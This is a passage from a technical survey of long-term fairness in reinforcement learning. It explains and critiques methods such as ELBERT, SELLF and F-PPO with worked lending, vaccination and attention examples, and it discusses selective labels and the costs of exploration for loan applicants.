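$$\eta_g^S = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t S_g(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad \eta_g^D = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_g(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Group $g$'s long-term benefit rate is $z_g = \eta_g^S/\eta_g^D$. In lending, this is a true positive rate over the whole future. The bias $b$ is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, and the equal long-term benefit rate criterion (ELBERT) requires it to be small. The algorithm maximises $J(\theta) - \alpha b^2$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of fairness relative to return.

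A ratio of two sums is not itself a sum over steps, so it has no value function, and constrained algorithms such as CPO can't handle it directly. But the numerator and the denominator are ordinary sums, and the quotient rule from calculus separates them:

$$\nabla_\theta z_g = \frac{\nabla_\theta\eta_g^S}{\eta_g^D} - \frac{\eta_g^S\,\nabla_\theta\eta_g^D}{(\eta_g^D)^2} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\eta_g^S - z_g\,\nabla_\theta\eta_g^D}{\eta_g^D} .$$

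Both gradients on the right have the same form as the gradient of the return, so each has its own advantage. Let $A_g^S$ be the extra supply that group $g$ can expect after an action, compared with the policy's average action in that state, and let $A_g^D$ be the same for demand. With two groups, $b^2 = (z_1-z_2)^2$, and the chain rule gives the fairness-aware advantage

$$A^{\text{fair}} = A - 2\alpha(z_1-z_2)\left[\frac{A_1^S - z_1A_1^D}{\eta_1^D} - \frac{A_2^S - z_2A_2^D}{\eta_2^D}\right].$$

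PPO then uses $A^{\text{fair}}$ in place of the ordinary advantage.

Suppose group 1 has an expected supply of 32 and a demand of 40, and group 2 a supply of 18 and a demand of 30. Their rates are 0.80 and 0.60. If the bank approved an applicant, their group's supply would rise by 0.6 and its demand by 0.2, because people whose scores rise are more likely to repay in future.

| | Applicant in group 1 | Applicant in group 2 |
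|---|---|---|
| Effect on the group's rate | (0.6 − 0.80 × 0.2) / 40 = 0.011 | (0.6 − 0.60 × 0.2) / 30 = 0.016 |
| Change in the advantage | −0.0044α | +0.0064α |

Unlike A-PPO, which only deducts, this algorithm adds a bonus when an approval narrows the gap. The effects of 0.6 and 0.2 also include all the decision's later consequences, whereas A-PPO accounts for only one step ahead. No part of the penalty cancels out as the value-thresholding term does, because supply and demand advantages measure differences between actions.

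The derivation also avoids the problem of the missing state variable. Supply and demand at each step depend only on the current state and decision, so their value functions need no record of the past. The totals $\eta_g^S$ and $\eta_g^D$ are properties of the whole policy, and the algorithm estimates them from recorded runs.

Discounting brings back a mild form of temporal discrimination, because later approvals count for less than earlier ones. Xu and colleagues use discounted totals in training but calculate the bias they report from undiscounted totals, so the two quantities are not exactly the same.

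The bias depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates, so with more than two groups, the others would give the policy no signal. The algorithm therefore replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth versions that give every group some influence. For $M$ groups, the smooth bias exceeds the true one by at most $2\log M/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ controls the smoothing. With five sites and $\kappa = 20$, the value used in the tests, this bound is 0.16. The final bias was the same with $\kappa = 100$ but larger with $\kappa = 1$.

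### Fair on average or fair in every run

ELBERT averages supply and demand over many runs before it compares the groups. A bank that strongly favoured group 1 in half its runs and group 2 in the other half could therefore have no bias by this measure.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. One policy tosses a coin and gives one unit of reward to one of two users. Another always gives each user slightly less than half a unit. The coin toss gives each user half a unit on average, so it looks slightly better, but one user ends every run with nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore score each run for fairness and then average the scores.

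The order of these two operations determines whether a policy needs memory. A standard result on Markov decision processes is that for any policy with memory, some randomised policy based only on the current state achieves the same expected totals. ELBERT's objective contains only expected totals, so memory could not improve it for a policy with access to the full state. The lending policy has access to less than the full state, so memory might still help it. Fairness within each run requires a policy to take into account what has already happened in that run. Fan and colleagues' algorithm tracks the rewards each user has already received and chooses the action with the best combination of past and expected future rewards.

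Fairness within each run is much harder to optimize. Fan and colleagues measure it with Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the users' rewards, which is zero if any user gets nothing. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best average score, even in an environment without randomness. An efficient method does exist for averaging each user's rewards across runs before taking the geometric mean.

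In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) defend averaging first, arguing that a high average of per-run scores can't guarantee fair treatment. They also argue that the fairest action depends on the rewards so far, so they add these rewards to the state. By the result above, this is strictly necessary only for the objective that Fan and colleagues use. The paper's method may be more useful here. It leaves a trained policy unchanged and adjusts the action probabilities with a separate network that takes the accumulated rewards as input. A similar network could let a trained lending policy respond to its current gap without retraining.

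A real bank has only one history, so an opposite bias in another simulated run does not help its customers. This is a reason to measure fairness within each run rather than on average across runs. But in a long run with thousands of largely independent decisions, each group's rate will usually be close to its average, so the two approaches should nearly agree. They can differ more in the vaccination task, where a run has only 20 steps and at most one dose per step.

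### Lending and two harder tests

Xu and colleagues made their main comparison on the original lending simulation and on their harder versions of the other two. In the harder vaccination task, a recovered person has a 0.2 probability of becoming susceptible again at each step.

In the new attention task, the monitor has 30 units of attention for five sites, with 107.5 incidents expected at the first step, so it can discover at most about 28% of them. One step without attention also raises the incident rate at the quietest site by 2, and each unit of attention lowers it by 0.04, so reversing the increase takes 50 units. At the busiest site, it takes 20. Keeping incidents down therefore favors neglecting the busiest sites, which already have the most incidents.

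| | Lending | Harder vaccination | Harder attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias with ELBERT | 0.02 | 0.01 | Lowest of the four |
| Bias with R-PPO | More than 0.08 | 0.01 | Higher |
| Bias with A-PPO | More than 0.08 | Relatively large | Higher |
| Reward with ELBERT | High | Equal to G-PPO, above R-PPO and A-PPO | Highest of the four |

In lending, the true positive rates of both groups rose during training, so ELBERT didn't reduce bias by lowering the better-off group's rate. In vaccination, R-PPO matched ELBERT's low bias but earned much less reward.

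How much of this comes from the method depends on how carefully Xu and colleagues tuned its competitors.

| | ELBERT, α | R-PPO, penalty weight | A-PPO, β₁ and β₂ | A-PPO, tolerance ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 200,000 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Vaccination, original | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Vaccination, harder | 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Attention, original | 50 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Attention, harder | 20,000 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

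For the harder attention task, Xu and colleagues multiplied ELBERT's weight by 400 and doubled R-PPO's, but left A-PPO's unchanged. A-PPO's penalty was also weaker than in Yu and colleagues' original experiments. Relative to the ordinary advantage, its decrease-in-violation term had half the original weight in lending and about a quarter in vaccination. Xu and colleagues' formula for A-PPO also omits min-max normalisation, without which the penalty shrinks as the record grows. A-PPO might have done considerably better with its original settings.

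The comparison with R-PPO is more convincing. In lending and vaccination, R-PPO used the same penalty weights as in the original experiments, and ELBERT's bias in lending was still less than a quarter of R-PPO's. This is good evidence for deriving the gradient of the long-run ratio instead of penalising the running disparity.

### When demand changes instead of supply

ELBERT needs one value network for the reward and two for each group, one for supply and one for demand. That makes five networks for two groups and eleven for five sites, while A-PPO needs only one.

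A more serious limit is that a ratio can rise because its denominator falls. In lending, Xu and colleagues found that the bias shrank both because supply to the disadvantaged group rose and because demand fell, meaning that fewer applicants in that group would repay a loan.

The formula can reward this. Suppose an action makes one future applicant in group 2 unable to repay. Demand falls by 1, and supply falls by $p$, the probability that the bank would have approved that person. The group's rate changes by $(z_2-p)/\eta_2^D$, which is positive if the person was less likely than average to get a loan. With the earlier numbers and $p = 0.1$, the rate rises by 0.5/30, half the increase from approving a good applicant whom the bank would otherwise have refused.

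Xu and colleagues do not explain the fall in demand in lending, but risky loans are a plausible cause. If the bank lends to more low-scoring people in group 2, it approves more who would repay but also more who default. The defaulters' scores drop, and fewer of them would repay next time. Liu and colleagues described this kind of harm for demographic parity, and here it would count as progress towards equal opportunity.

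In the harder attention task, the bias fell largely because incidents became rarer at the worst-covered site and more common at the best-covered one. The decline is welcome, but the increase helps no one, even though it brings the two sites' discovery rates closer together.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion ignores the level of demand, and they propose adding $\zeta\,\eta_1^D$ to the objective, where group 1 now stands for the disadvantaged group. This term rewards the policy for keeping that group's demand high. The only change to the algorithm is an extra term $\zeta A_1^D$ in the advantage, and the algorithm already has the network that estimates it. They report no run with this term because demand fell only mildly in their lending test.

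## When outcomes are seen only for people who are accepted

The true positive rates in A-PPO, R-PPO and ELBERT depend on how many refused applicants would have repaid. This number is available in a simulation, but a real bank cannot observe it. Researchers call outcomes like repayment selective labels, because decision-makers observe them only for people who received a positive decision. Courts have the same problem, since nobody can observe how a defendant in jail would have behaved on bail.

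Yu and colleagues write that their lending policies perform well without oracle access, meaning without information that only the simulator has. The finished policies do, but training them requires that information because the penalty uses the outcomes of rejected applicants, which a real lender would not see.

### A gap that is always zero

A bank could try to train A-PPO on the people it has accepted, since it knows their outcomes. But the true positive rate is the share of good applicants whom the bank approves, and among accepted people this is

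$$P(\text{approved}\mid\text{would repay, approved}) = 1 .$$

The measured rate is 100% in both groups whatever the bank does, so the measured gap is always zero. Neither of A-PPO's penalty terms applies when the gap is below the tolerance, so A-PPO becomes plain PPO. Tuning the penalty weights can't reveal the problem, because every choice looks perfectly fair.

In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Giovani Valdrighi, Isabel Valera and Marcos Medeiros Raimundo prove that two other measures also fail. Qualification parity compares the share of each group that would repay, and accuracy parity compares the share about whom the bank decides correctly. Among accepted people, both shares equal the proportion of borrowers who repay. The table applies both measures to the ten invented applicants per group used earlier to explain the true positive rate.

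| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, all applicants | 8/10 | 4/10 | 0.40 |
| Correct decisions, all applicants | 7/10 | 8/10 | −0.10 |
| Repaid, approved applicants only | 6/7 | 3/4 | 0.11 |

A bank that looked only at its borrowers would measure a gap of 0.11 in both qualification and accuracy. It would underestimate the qualification gap by almost three quarters and think its decisions were more accurate for group 1 when they are more accurate for group 2. Demographic parity doesn't depend on outcomes, so the bank can still measure it exactly.

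### Why more data may not help

Collecting more loans under the same rule does not show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a new bank that knows its applicants' credit scores but not how likely people with each score are to repay. The bank lends to everyone above an initial threshold, fits a model to the repayments, and from then on lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70%. If the initial threshold was 650 or higher, the resulting rule satisfied demographic parity but was practically useless, however much data the bank had collected.

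They also prove that a bank can permanently keep a lending rule that is too strict. Many learning algorithms change their rule only when it makes mistakes on the data. If a bank starts out too strict and all its borrowers repay, the data contain no mistakes, because the good applicants it turned away never appear in them, and the rule stays the same.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. The bank can then correct for its own selectiveness by weighting the applicants it approves. If it approves a certain kind of applicant with probability 0.1, it counts each one it approves ten times, to represent the nine similar people it refused. A PPO policy chooses at random, so it explores early in training, but its probability of accepting some kinds of applicant may later fall close to zero. Kilbertus and colleagues also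 assume that the population stays the same, which is false when loans change credit scores.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

Valdrighi and colleagues deal with a changing population by training a second model to predict whether each refused applicant would have repaid. The bank computes an observed disparity from real outcomes for accepted applicants and predictions for refused ones. The difference between the observed and true disparities depends on each group's refusal rate $r_j$ and prediction error $\epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is the predicted share of good applicants among those refused in group $j$ minus the true share.

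Let $\Delta$ now be the signed gap, group 1 minus group 2, and $\tilde\Delta$ its observed version. For qualification parity,

$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta + (r_1\epsilon_1 - r_2\epsilon_2),$$

and for accuracy parity the bias in brackets has a minus sign in front. For equality of opportunity, the errors rescale each group's true positive rate:

$$\widetilde{\text{TPR}}_j = \text{TPR}_j\left(1-\frac{r_j\,\epsilon_j}{\tilde q_j}\right),$$

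where $\tilde q_j$ is the share of the group that repaid or that the model predicts would have repaid. Errors matter more in a group that the bank refuses more often, because more of its outcomes are predictions.

Suppose 100 people apply from each group. The model is right about group 1 but too pessimistic about group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 64 | 30 |
| Approved and defaulted | 6 | 10 |
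| Refused, would have repaid | 16 | 20 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 14 | 40 |
| Refused, predicted to repay | 16 | 8 |
| True positive rate | 64/80 = 0.80 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| Observed true positive rate | 64/80 = 0.80 | 30/38 = 0.79 |

In group 2 the error is (8 − 20)/60 = −0.20 and the refusal rate is 0.60, which gives a product of −0.12. The formula multiplies the true rate of 0.60 by 1 + 0.12/0.38 = 1.32, which gives 0.79. The observed gap is therefore 0.01 instead of the true 0.20, and with a tolerance of 0.05 the penalty would switch off. The same error exaggerates the gap in qualification from 0.30 to 0.42, and turns an accuracy gap of 0.08 in favour of group 1 into an apparent gap of 0.04 in favour of group 2.

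A policy trained on the observed gap could therefore exploit the model's mistakes, so Valdrighi and colleagues also limit the bias. For qualification and accuracy, if the observed gap and the bias are each at most $\omega/2$, the true gap is at most $\omega$. For equality of opportunity, the bias is the difference between the groups in $r_j\epsilon_j/\tilde q_j$, and both limits shrink further if the model's predictions for a group are too favorable. In the example, the observed gap of 0.01 is within the limit of 0.025, but the bias of 0.12/0.38 = 0.32 exceeds its limit, so the policy correctly fails the test.

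The bank can't compute that bias, because it doesn't know the true outcomes of the people it refused. It can estimate the model's error from accepted people, giving more weight to those who resemble the refused. The estimate's margin of error grows as the accepted and refused populations become less alike, and shrinks as the bank accepts more people.

The published proof has a gap at this step. The margin limits the error only from above, but the proof uses it as a limit in both directions. If the estimated error for group 2 is −0.20 and the margin is 0.21, the upper bound is 0.01, and the bank could pass the test with a true gap of 0.20. The proof therefore does not cover the excessive pessimism about refused people described in the example. The proof looks easy to repair, since the same bound should also apply to the error with its sign reversed.

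### How SELLF works

The training algorithm built on these conditions is SELLF, short for Selective Labels in Long-term Fairness. It runs PPO and trains the prediction model on the repayments that come in. From the advantage it subtracts

$$\beta_1\max\bigl(|\tilde\Delta_t|-\omega/2,\ 0\bigr),$$

which is A-PPO's value-thresholding term with the observed gap and half the tolerance.

SELLF also adds a penalty to PPO's loss, with weight $\beta_2$, to keep the accepted and refused populations similar. For each kind of applicant, it divides the current chance of refusal by the chance that at least one policy so far would have accepted them. If these chances are 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is 9, so each accepted person represents nine refused ones. If both are 0.5, the ratio is 1. The penalty grows with the square of this ratio (81 in the first case and 1 in the second), so the policy can reduce it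 most easily by accepting more people of the kinds that the bank almost always refuses.

Without this term, the largest weight in the lending simulation rose above 150 in the disadvantaged group and reached about 10 in the other, so the bank's knowledge of the disadvantaged group was much less reliable. At $\beta_2 = 0.1$, the difference between the true and observed gaps almost disappeared. At 0.2, the policy accepted too many people who would default, and the true gap in accuracy was larger than at any of the other four settings.

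In a separate lending test, the observed gap in true positive rates fell from 0.30 to 0.02 as the fairness penalty weight $\beta_1$ rose from 1 to 10. This suggests that value-thresholding works in SELLF, but $\beta_2$ was above zero throughout. If the code standardises advantages, a larger $\beta_1$ also weakens the profit signal relative to the term that rewards acceptance, which alone could narrow the gap. Varying $\beta_1$ with $\beta_2$ at zero would separate the two effects.

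SELLF's guarantee requires two assumptions. The first is overlap, which means that any kind of applicant the bank might refuse must have had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. The second is that the groups' dynamics are stationary, so that a given applicant's chance of repaying and the effect of a loan stay the same over time. A recession would violate the second assumption, and Valdrighi and colleagues suggest retraining periodically. The formula for the weights also treats all the policies as if they had faced the same mix of applicants, although each policy changes that mix.

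### The tests

The three simulations start from real data and add simple invented dynamics. In the lending simulation, the fairness measure is equality of opportunity. A repayment raises the applicant's credit score by one, and a default lowers it by one. The recidivism simulation uses the COMPAS records of American defendants, and its fairness measure is accuracy parity. The decision is bail or jail, and reoffending on bail adds to a defendant's prior offences. The school admission simulation uses data from Brazil's national exam, and its fairness measure is qualification parity. The decision is who gets a place on a preparatory programme, which raises the chance of passing later.

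Valdrighi and colleagues trained each algorithm for 500,000 steps and ran the finished policy ten times. The version of A-PPO with true labels uses the outcomes of refused people, which no real decision-maker could see. The semi-random version of SELLF is designed to break the overlap assumption by refusing everyone whose acceptance probability is below 0.25.

| | Lending: disparity | Lending: reward | Recidivism: disparity | Recidivism: reward | School: disparity | School: reward |
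|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 999 | 0.15 | 1,220 |
| A-PPO | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 839 | 0.14 | 1,203 |
| A-PPO, true labels | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 920 | 0.12 | 1,069 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 | 0.13 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 1,162 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 | 0.12 | 758 | 0.18 | 1,211 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 991 | 0.12 | 1,132 |
| SELLF, semi-random | 0.05 | 1,326 | 0.02 | 956 | 0.14 | 1,158 |

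The rewards include a starting balance of 1,000. In lending, PPO therefore gained 625, SELLF 246 and A-PPO with true labels 157.

The lending results match the theory. Without true labels, A-PPO did no better than PPO, because its measured gap was always zero. When it had true labels, it cut the disparity to 0.05. SELLF achieved lower disparity and higher reward than A-PPO with true labels, although it had less information.

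That is surprising, and Valdrighi and colleagues attribute the higher reward to SELLF's higher acceptance rate. Lending to more people may also explain the smaller disparity. A bank that accepts everyone has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, so the term that encourages acceptance also pushes towards equality of opportunity, separately from its effect on measurement. Running A-PPO with true labels and the same extra term would show how much of SELLF's better results comes from accepting more people, but they don't report such a run.

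The other two tests are less clear. In recidivism, A-PPO had a larger disparity with true labels than without them (0.08 against 0.06), but this may be chance, since Valdrighi and colleagues trained each algorithm only once. The lending results give a rough idea of how much training runs vary. ELBERT had no working fairness signal there either, because it too received outcomes only for accepted people, yet its disparity was 0.08 lower than PPO's. A difference of 0.02 between single runs is therefore weak evidence.

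No algorithm made a profit in recidivism, where a reoffence costs nine times what a successful bail decision earns. FOCOPS ended with exactly its starting balance, which suggests that it jailed everyone. In school admission, no algorithm came near the target of 0.05. SELLF and A-PPO with true labels were both at 0.12, and PPO was at 0.15. Qualification depends largely on where the groups start and only to a limited extent on the decisions.

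Results are just as mixed for other combinations of simulation and fairness measure. In lending, SELLF had a disparity of 0.07 on accuracy parity, compared with 0.04 for plain PPO, probably because SELLF lent to more people who defaulted. Every algorithm had a disparity of 0.42 on qualification parity in lending. In recidivism, FOCOPS and the semi-random SELLF reached a disparity of zero on equality of opportunity by granting bail to almost nobody. In school admission, FOCOPS reached 0.05 on the same measure with as much reward as PPO, while SELLF reached 0.04 with less reward.

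SELLF works well against the specific failure in lending, where it reduced the true gap from 0.38 to 0.03 without using any refused applicant's outcome. The tests give much less reason to prefer it for other measures.

### What exploration costs the applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, although they write in the conference summary of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that their results prove "it is possible to deploy fair AI in real-world scenarios". SELLF also has to make hundreds of thousands of decisions while it learns. The paper proposes a version that learns from historical records as future work, because using an unfinished policy on people may not be feasible where the stakes are high.

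In lending, exploration means giving loans to people the bank would normally refuse. In the simulation, people with a score of 2 or less default more often than they repay, so exploratory loans to them lower their scores on average. SELLF's extra term favors acceptance most where past acceptances are rarest. In lending, that was the disadvantaged group, so it would get most of the exploratory loans and most of the resulting defaults.

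*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek, 2021) found a similar pattern in a more general setting, where exploring means giving someone a treatment that may be worse. Policies that minimize the total harm from exploration place it on the most disadvantaged groups whenever possible. The paper derives alternatives that share the harm more fairly but perform slightly worse overall, and tests them on dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

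Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that a random policy may give two people with the same record different decisions. This could breach non-discrimination law, and customers may not accept it as fair. The benefit of randomness can also come late. They note that in Kilbertus and colleagues' experiments, random policies overtook the fixed rule only at step 50.

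Most proposals therefore limit which people can face a random decision. Kilbertus and colleagues reject full randomisation as unethical because it would mean releasing defendants by coin flip. They suggest always accepting people who are predicted to repay and randomising decisions only for the rest. Lee and colleagues limit exploration further, to applicants who fall between clear acceptance and clear refusal. In their simulation of ten quarters of lending, however, the methods that explored this group gave results very similar to those of a method without exploration. Fairness improved most under a method that used predicted outcomes for refused applicants, and only when the simulated data were biased.

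A South African lender tried something close to this in a study by Karlan and Zinman (2007), *Expanding Credit Access*. The company made small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. Loan officers divided rejected applicants into marginal and hopeless cases, and a computer randomly selected some of the marginal ones for them to approve. The officers, who were paid to avoid risk, complied in 53% of cases. The study covered 787 applicants, according to J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*.

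Six to twelve months later, applicants selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry than those not selected. After 15 to 27 months, they were also more likely to have a credit score, though their scores were no better. Karlan and Zinman found worse results on depression and stress. J-PAL reports in more detail that men had more stress but fewer symptoms of depression, and that there were no significant effects among women. The extra loans seem to have been profitable, though much less so than the lender's ordinary ones.

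The experiment shows that exploratory lending can help borrowers, even at a very high interest rate. But the lender did not tell applicants that its decision was partly random, and a bank that trained SELLF on its customers would have to decide whether to tell them.

A bank that won't explore can still report the range of gaps consistent with its data. In the example with 100 applicants per group, any number of the 60 people refused in group 2 might have repaid, so the group's true positive rate could be anywhere from 30/90 = 0.33 to 1. For group 1 the range is 64/94 = 0.68 to 1. The gap could therefore be as large as 0.67 in favour of group 1 or 0.32 in favour of group 2. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) derives ranges of this kind for the best achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy. A single estimate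 can replace the range if the recorded data account for everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Limited exploration may be enough for equality of opportunity, because the true positive rate counts only people who would repay, and few of the weakest applicants would. Suppose the bank tests everyone it refused in group 2 except the 30 weakest, assumes those 30 would all default, and is wrong about two. It estimates the true positive rate as 30/48 = 0.63 instead of 30/50 = 0.60. The semi-random SELLF, which also left out the least promising applicants, still kept the lending gap at 0.05. Limited exploration works only if the bank is right about who the weakest applicants are, and the bank has the least evidence about the group it has refused most often.

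## Equal decisions and equal qualifications

Even if a bank knew whether every refused applicant would have repaid, equal true positive rates would show only that it approved the same share of good applicants in each group. The gap between the groups' credit scores could still be growing. Yu and colleagues penalise differences in how groups are treated, such as in the share of good applicants approved or of incidents discovered. Other researchers hold that long-term fairness concerns the state people end up in, such as their credit scores or health.

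### Equal approval, unequal scores

Suppose everyone in group 1 has a credit score of 6 and repays with probability 0.9, while everyone in group 2 has a score of 4 and repays with probability 0.6. Repayment raises the score by one point and default lowers it by one. A loan therefore adds 0.8 points on average in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2. The bank chooses borrowers at random within each group.

| | Approve 50% of both groups | Approve 20% of group 1, 80% of group 2 |
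|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 0 | 0.60 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average gain in group 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Average gain in group 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Gap in average scores afterwards | 2.30 | 2.00 |

The first policy satisfies both demographic parity and equality of opportunity, so A-PPO has nothing to penalise, but the score gap still grows. The second policy stops the growth only by turning away most of the people with the highest chance of repaying. Even if the bank lent to everyone in group 2 and nobody in group 1, the gap would shrink by only 0.2 points per round.

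A rule about treatment therefore doesn't correct inherited differences and can allow them to grow, while a rule about states doesn't cover how the bank treats people along the way. Hu and Zhang make both points, and add that the law may require equal treatment at every step. If the groups were racial, the second policy would probably violate the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits lenders from letting race, age or religion influence their decisions. Yu and colleagues partly concede the limits of their own view, warning that a policy can satisfy the chosen fairness measure and still behave unfairly from another perspective.

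*Designing Long term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* takes the state view furthest. It looks for a fixed policy that eventually brings the population to a chosen fair state from any starting point, assuming the dynamics stay constant. The two methods below are closer to A-PPO and use PPO to balance fairness against profit.

### Measuring the distance between groups

Yaowei Hu, Jacob Lear and Lu Zhang developed the first of these methods, F-PPO, in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*. They define long-term fairness as both groups having the same distribution of features, such as credit scores. Following A-PPO, they add a fairness term to the advantage, but they base it on the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two groups' distributions.

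This distance is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. For whole-number scores, it is

$$W = \sum_k \bigl|F_1(k)-F_2(k)\bigr| ,$$

where $F_j(k)$ is the share of group $j$ with a score of $k$ or lower. Take a scale with three scores.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The share scoring 1 or lower is 0.2 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, and the share scoring 2 or lower is 0.5 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2. The distance is the sum of the two differences, 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Moving 30% of group 2 up by two points would make the distributions equal, and 0.3 × 2 is also 0.6.

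Hu, Lear and Zhang chose this distance because it limits how unequal later decisions can be. If a policy's approval probability changes by at most $\ell$ per point of score, the gap in approval rates is at most $\ell W$. A policy that approves people with scores of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1 has $\ell = 0.5$, so the limit is 0.30. The actual approval rates are 65% and 35%, so the gap equals the limit. Hu, Lear and Zhang also prove a limit on the gap in true positive rates, under the extra assumption that equal shares of both groups would repay.

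Both results apply only to policies that base decisions on the features alone. The lending policies in these experiments also take the applicant's group as an input, so they could treat the groups differently even if the score distributions were identical.

The distance is also symmetric. It falls from 0.6 to 0.5 whether 10% of group 2 moves up from score 1 to score 2 or 10% of group 1 drops from score 3 to score 2. A loan to someone in group 1 who defaults can therefore count as progress, because the default lowers their score.

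### The new regulariser

Let $W_t$ be the distance at step $t$, $\Delta_t$ the gap in treatment after the current decision, and $\delta$ a tolerance. F-PPO replaces the advantage with $\hat A_t + \lambda R_t$, where $\lambda$ is a weight and

$$R_t=\begin{cases}\min(0,\ W_t-W_{t+1}) & \text{if } \Delta_t>\delta\\ \max(0,\ W_t-W_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

F-PPO penalises decisions that push the distributions apart when treatment is unequal, and rewards decisions that bring them together when treatment is roughly equal. Suppose one decision raises the distance from 0.60 to 0.62 and another lowers it to 0.58. With a tolerance of 0.05, a treatment gap of 0.20 counts as unequal, so the first decision's term is −0.02 and the second's is 0. A gap of 0.03 counts as roughly equal, so the terms are 0 and +0.02.

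Hu, Lear and Zhang intend to leave the advantage unchanged when the two kinds of fairness conflict. But the formula tests the size of the treatment gap rather than its change, so when the distributions move apart, it penalizes even a decision that narrows the gap from 0.20 to 0.15.

The regulariser has to include $W_{t+1}$ because a penalty on the current distance alone would cancel out of the expected gradient, as A-PPO's value-thresholding term does. The regulariser has a one-step horizon, as A-PPO does, but this is more of a problem here because scores change slowly.

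In lending, F-PPO estimates the distributions over the last 300 steps. The paper doesn't make clear whether it uses the scores of recent applicants to do so. If it does, chance differences in who applies would affect the estimate far more than a single loan. Suppose a repaid loan moves 1% of a group up by one point. The next applicant's expected score rises by 0.01, and the average over 150 recent applicants from that group rises by less than 0.0001. But if an applicant with a score of 6 happens to replace one with a score of 3, the average rises by 0.02.

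### Replacing unfair decisions

F-PPO has a separate mechanism for fairness at each step, which Hu, Lear and Zhang call action massaging. After the policy picks an action, the algorithm checks whether another action would leave a smaller treatment gap. It switches to the fairer action if the policy's probabilities for the two actions differ by less than a threshold.

Suppose group 2 is behind, and the policy would approve a good applicant from that group with probability 0.55 and refuse with probability 0.45. The policy draws a refusal. The two probabilities differ by 0.10, which is below a threshold of 0.20, so the algorithm approves the loan instead.

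The threshold is supposed to limit replacements to decisions where the policy is nearly indifferent. In lending, it stays at zero for the first 17 training iterations and then rises. By the published formula, it reaches 0.71 at iteration 100 and 0.99 at iteration 350. The algorithm can then reverse even a decision the policy made with 99% probability, so by the end of training the replacement step works more like a hard rule than a tie-breaker.

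Equality of opportunity adds a practical difficulty. To know which action is fairer, the bank has to know whether the applicant would repay, or at least how likely repayment is, before it decides.

Training then treats the substitute as if the policy had chosen it. Hu, Lear and Zhang write that this needs no correction, but the policy gradient formula assumes that actions come from the policy's own probabilities, so the update no longer exactly follows the gradient of expected return.

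### F-PPO against A-PPO

Hu, Lear and Zhang compared the two methods in the same three settings that Yu and colleagues used. They report the results mostly as curves.

| | Lending | Attention allocation | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment measure | Gap in true positive rates | Deviation from equal shares of attention | Gap in vaccinations per new infection |
| State measure | Distance between credit score distributions | Distribution of incidents across sites | Distance between the communities' health states |
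| F-PPO, treatment | Gap below 0.1 | Fairly low gap | Much fairer than PPO |
| A-PPO, treatment | Gap below 0.1 | Fairest | Fairest |
| F-PPO, states | Fairest, and improving | Fairest | Fairest |
| A-PPO, states | Least fair, and worsening | Among the least fair | Not the fairest |
| Reward | Similar for all methods | High for F-PPO, among the lowest for A-PPO | Lowest for A-PPO |

The lending result matches the example at the start of this section. A-PPO kept the gap in true positive rates below 0.1 while the groups' credit score distributions moved further apart. Plain PPO treated the groups much less equally, but A-PPO ended with the larger distance between their scores.

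It's less clear why F-PPO did better. Hu, Lear and Zhang also trained a version without action replacement, but report only its treatment gap, which was larger or less stable. They don't report a version that uses action replacement without the Wasserstein term, so the improvement in scores could come from either part or both. The distance curve also doesn't show whether group 2 rose or group 1 fell.

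Under the treatment measure, attention allocation is fair when every site gets equal attention, however many incidents occur there. The original test instead defined fairness as discovering an equal share of the incidents at each site. It isn't obvious that a site with few incidents should get as much attention as a site with many, so a low score on the treatment measure is only weak evidence of fairness.

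A-PPO earned a low reward in the later vaccination test, but in the original paper it beat a policy that vaccinated the people with the most neighbours. These results need not conflict, because the hand-designed policy in the later test chose people with the most *infected* neighbours, which is a better rule for stopping an epidemic. That policy earned the highest reward of all. The original reward curves also seem to include a deduction for unfairness.

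### A separate value function for qualifications

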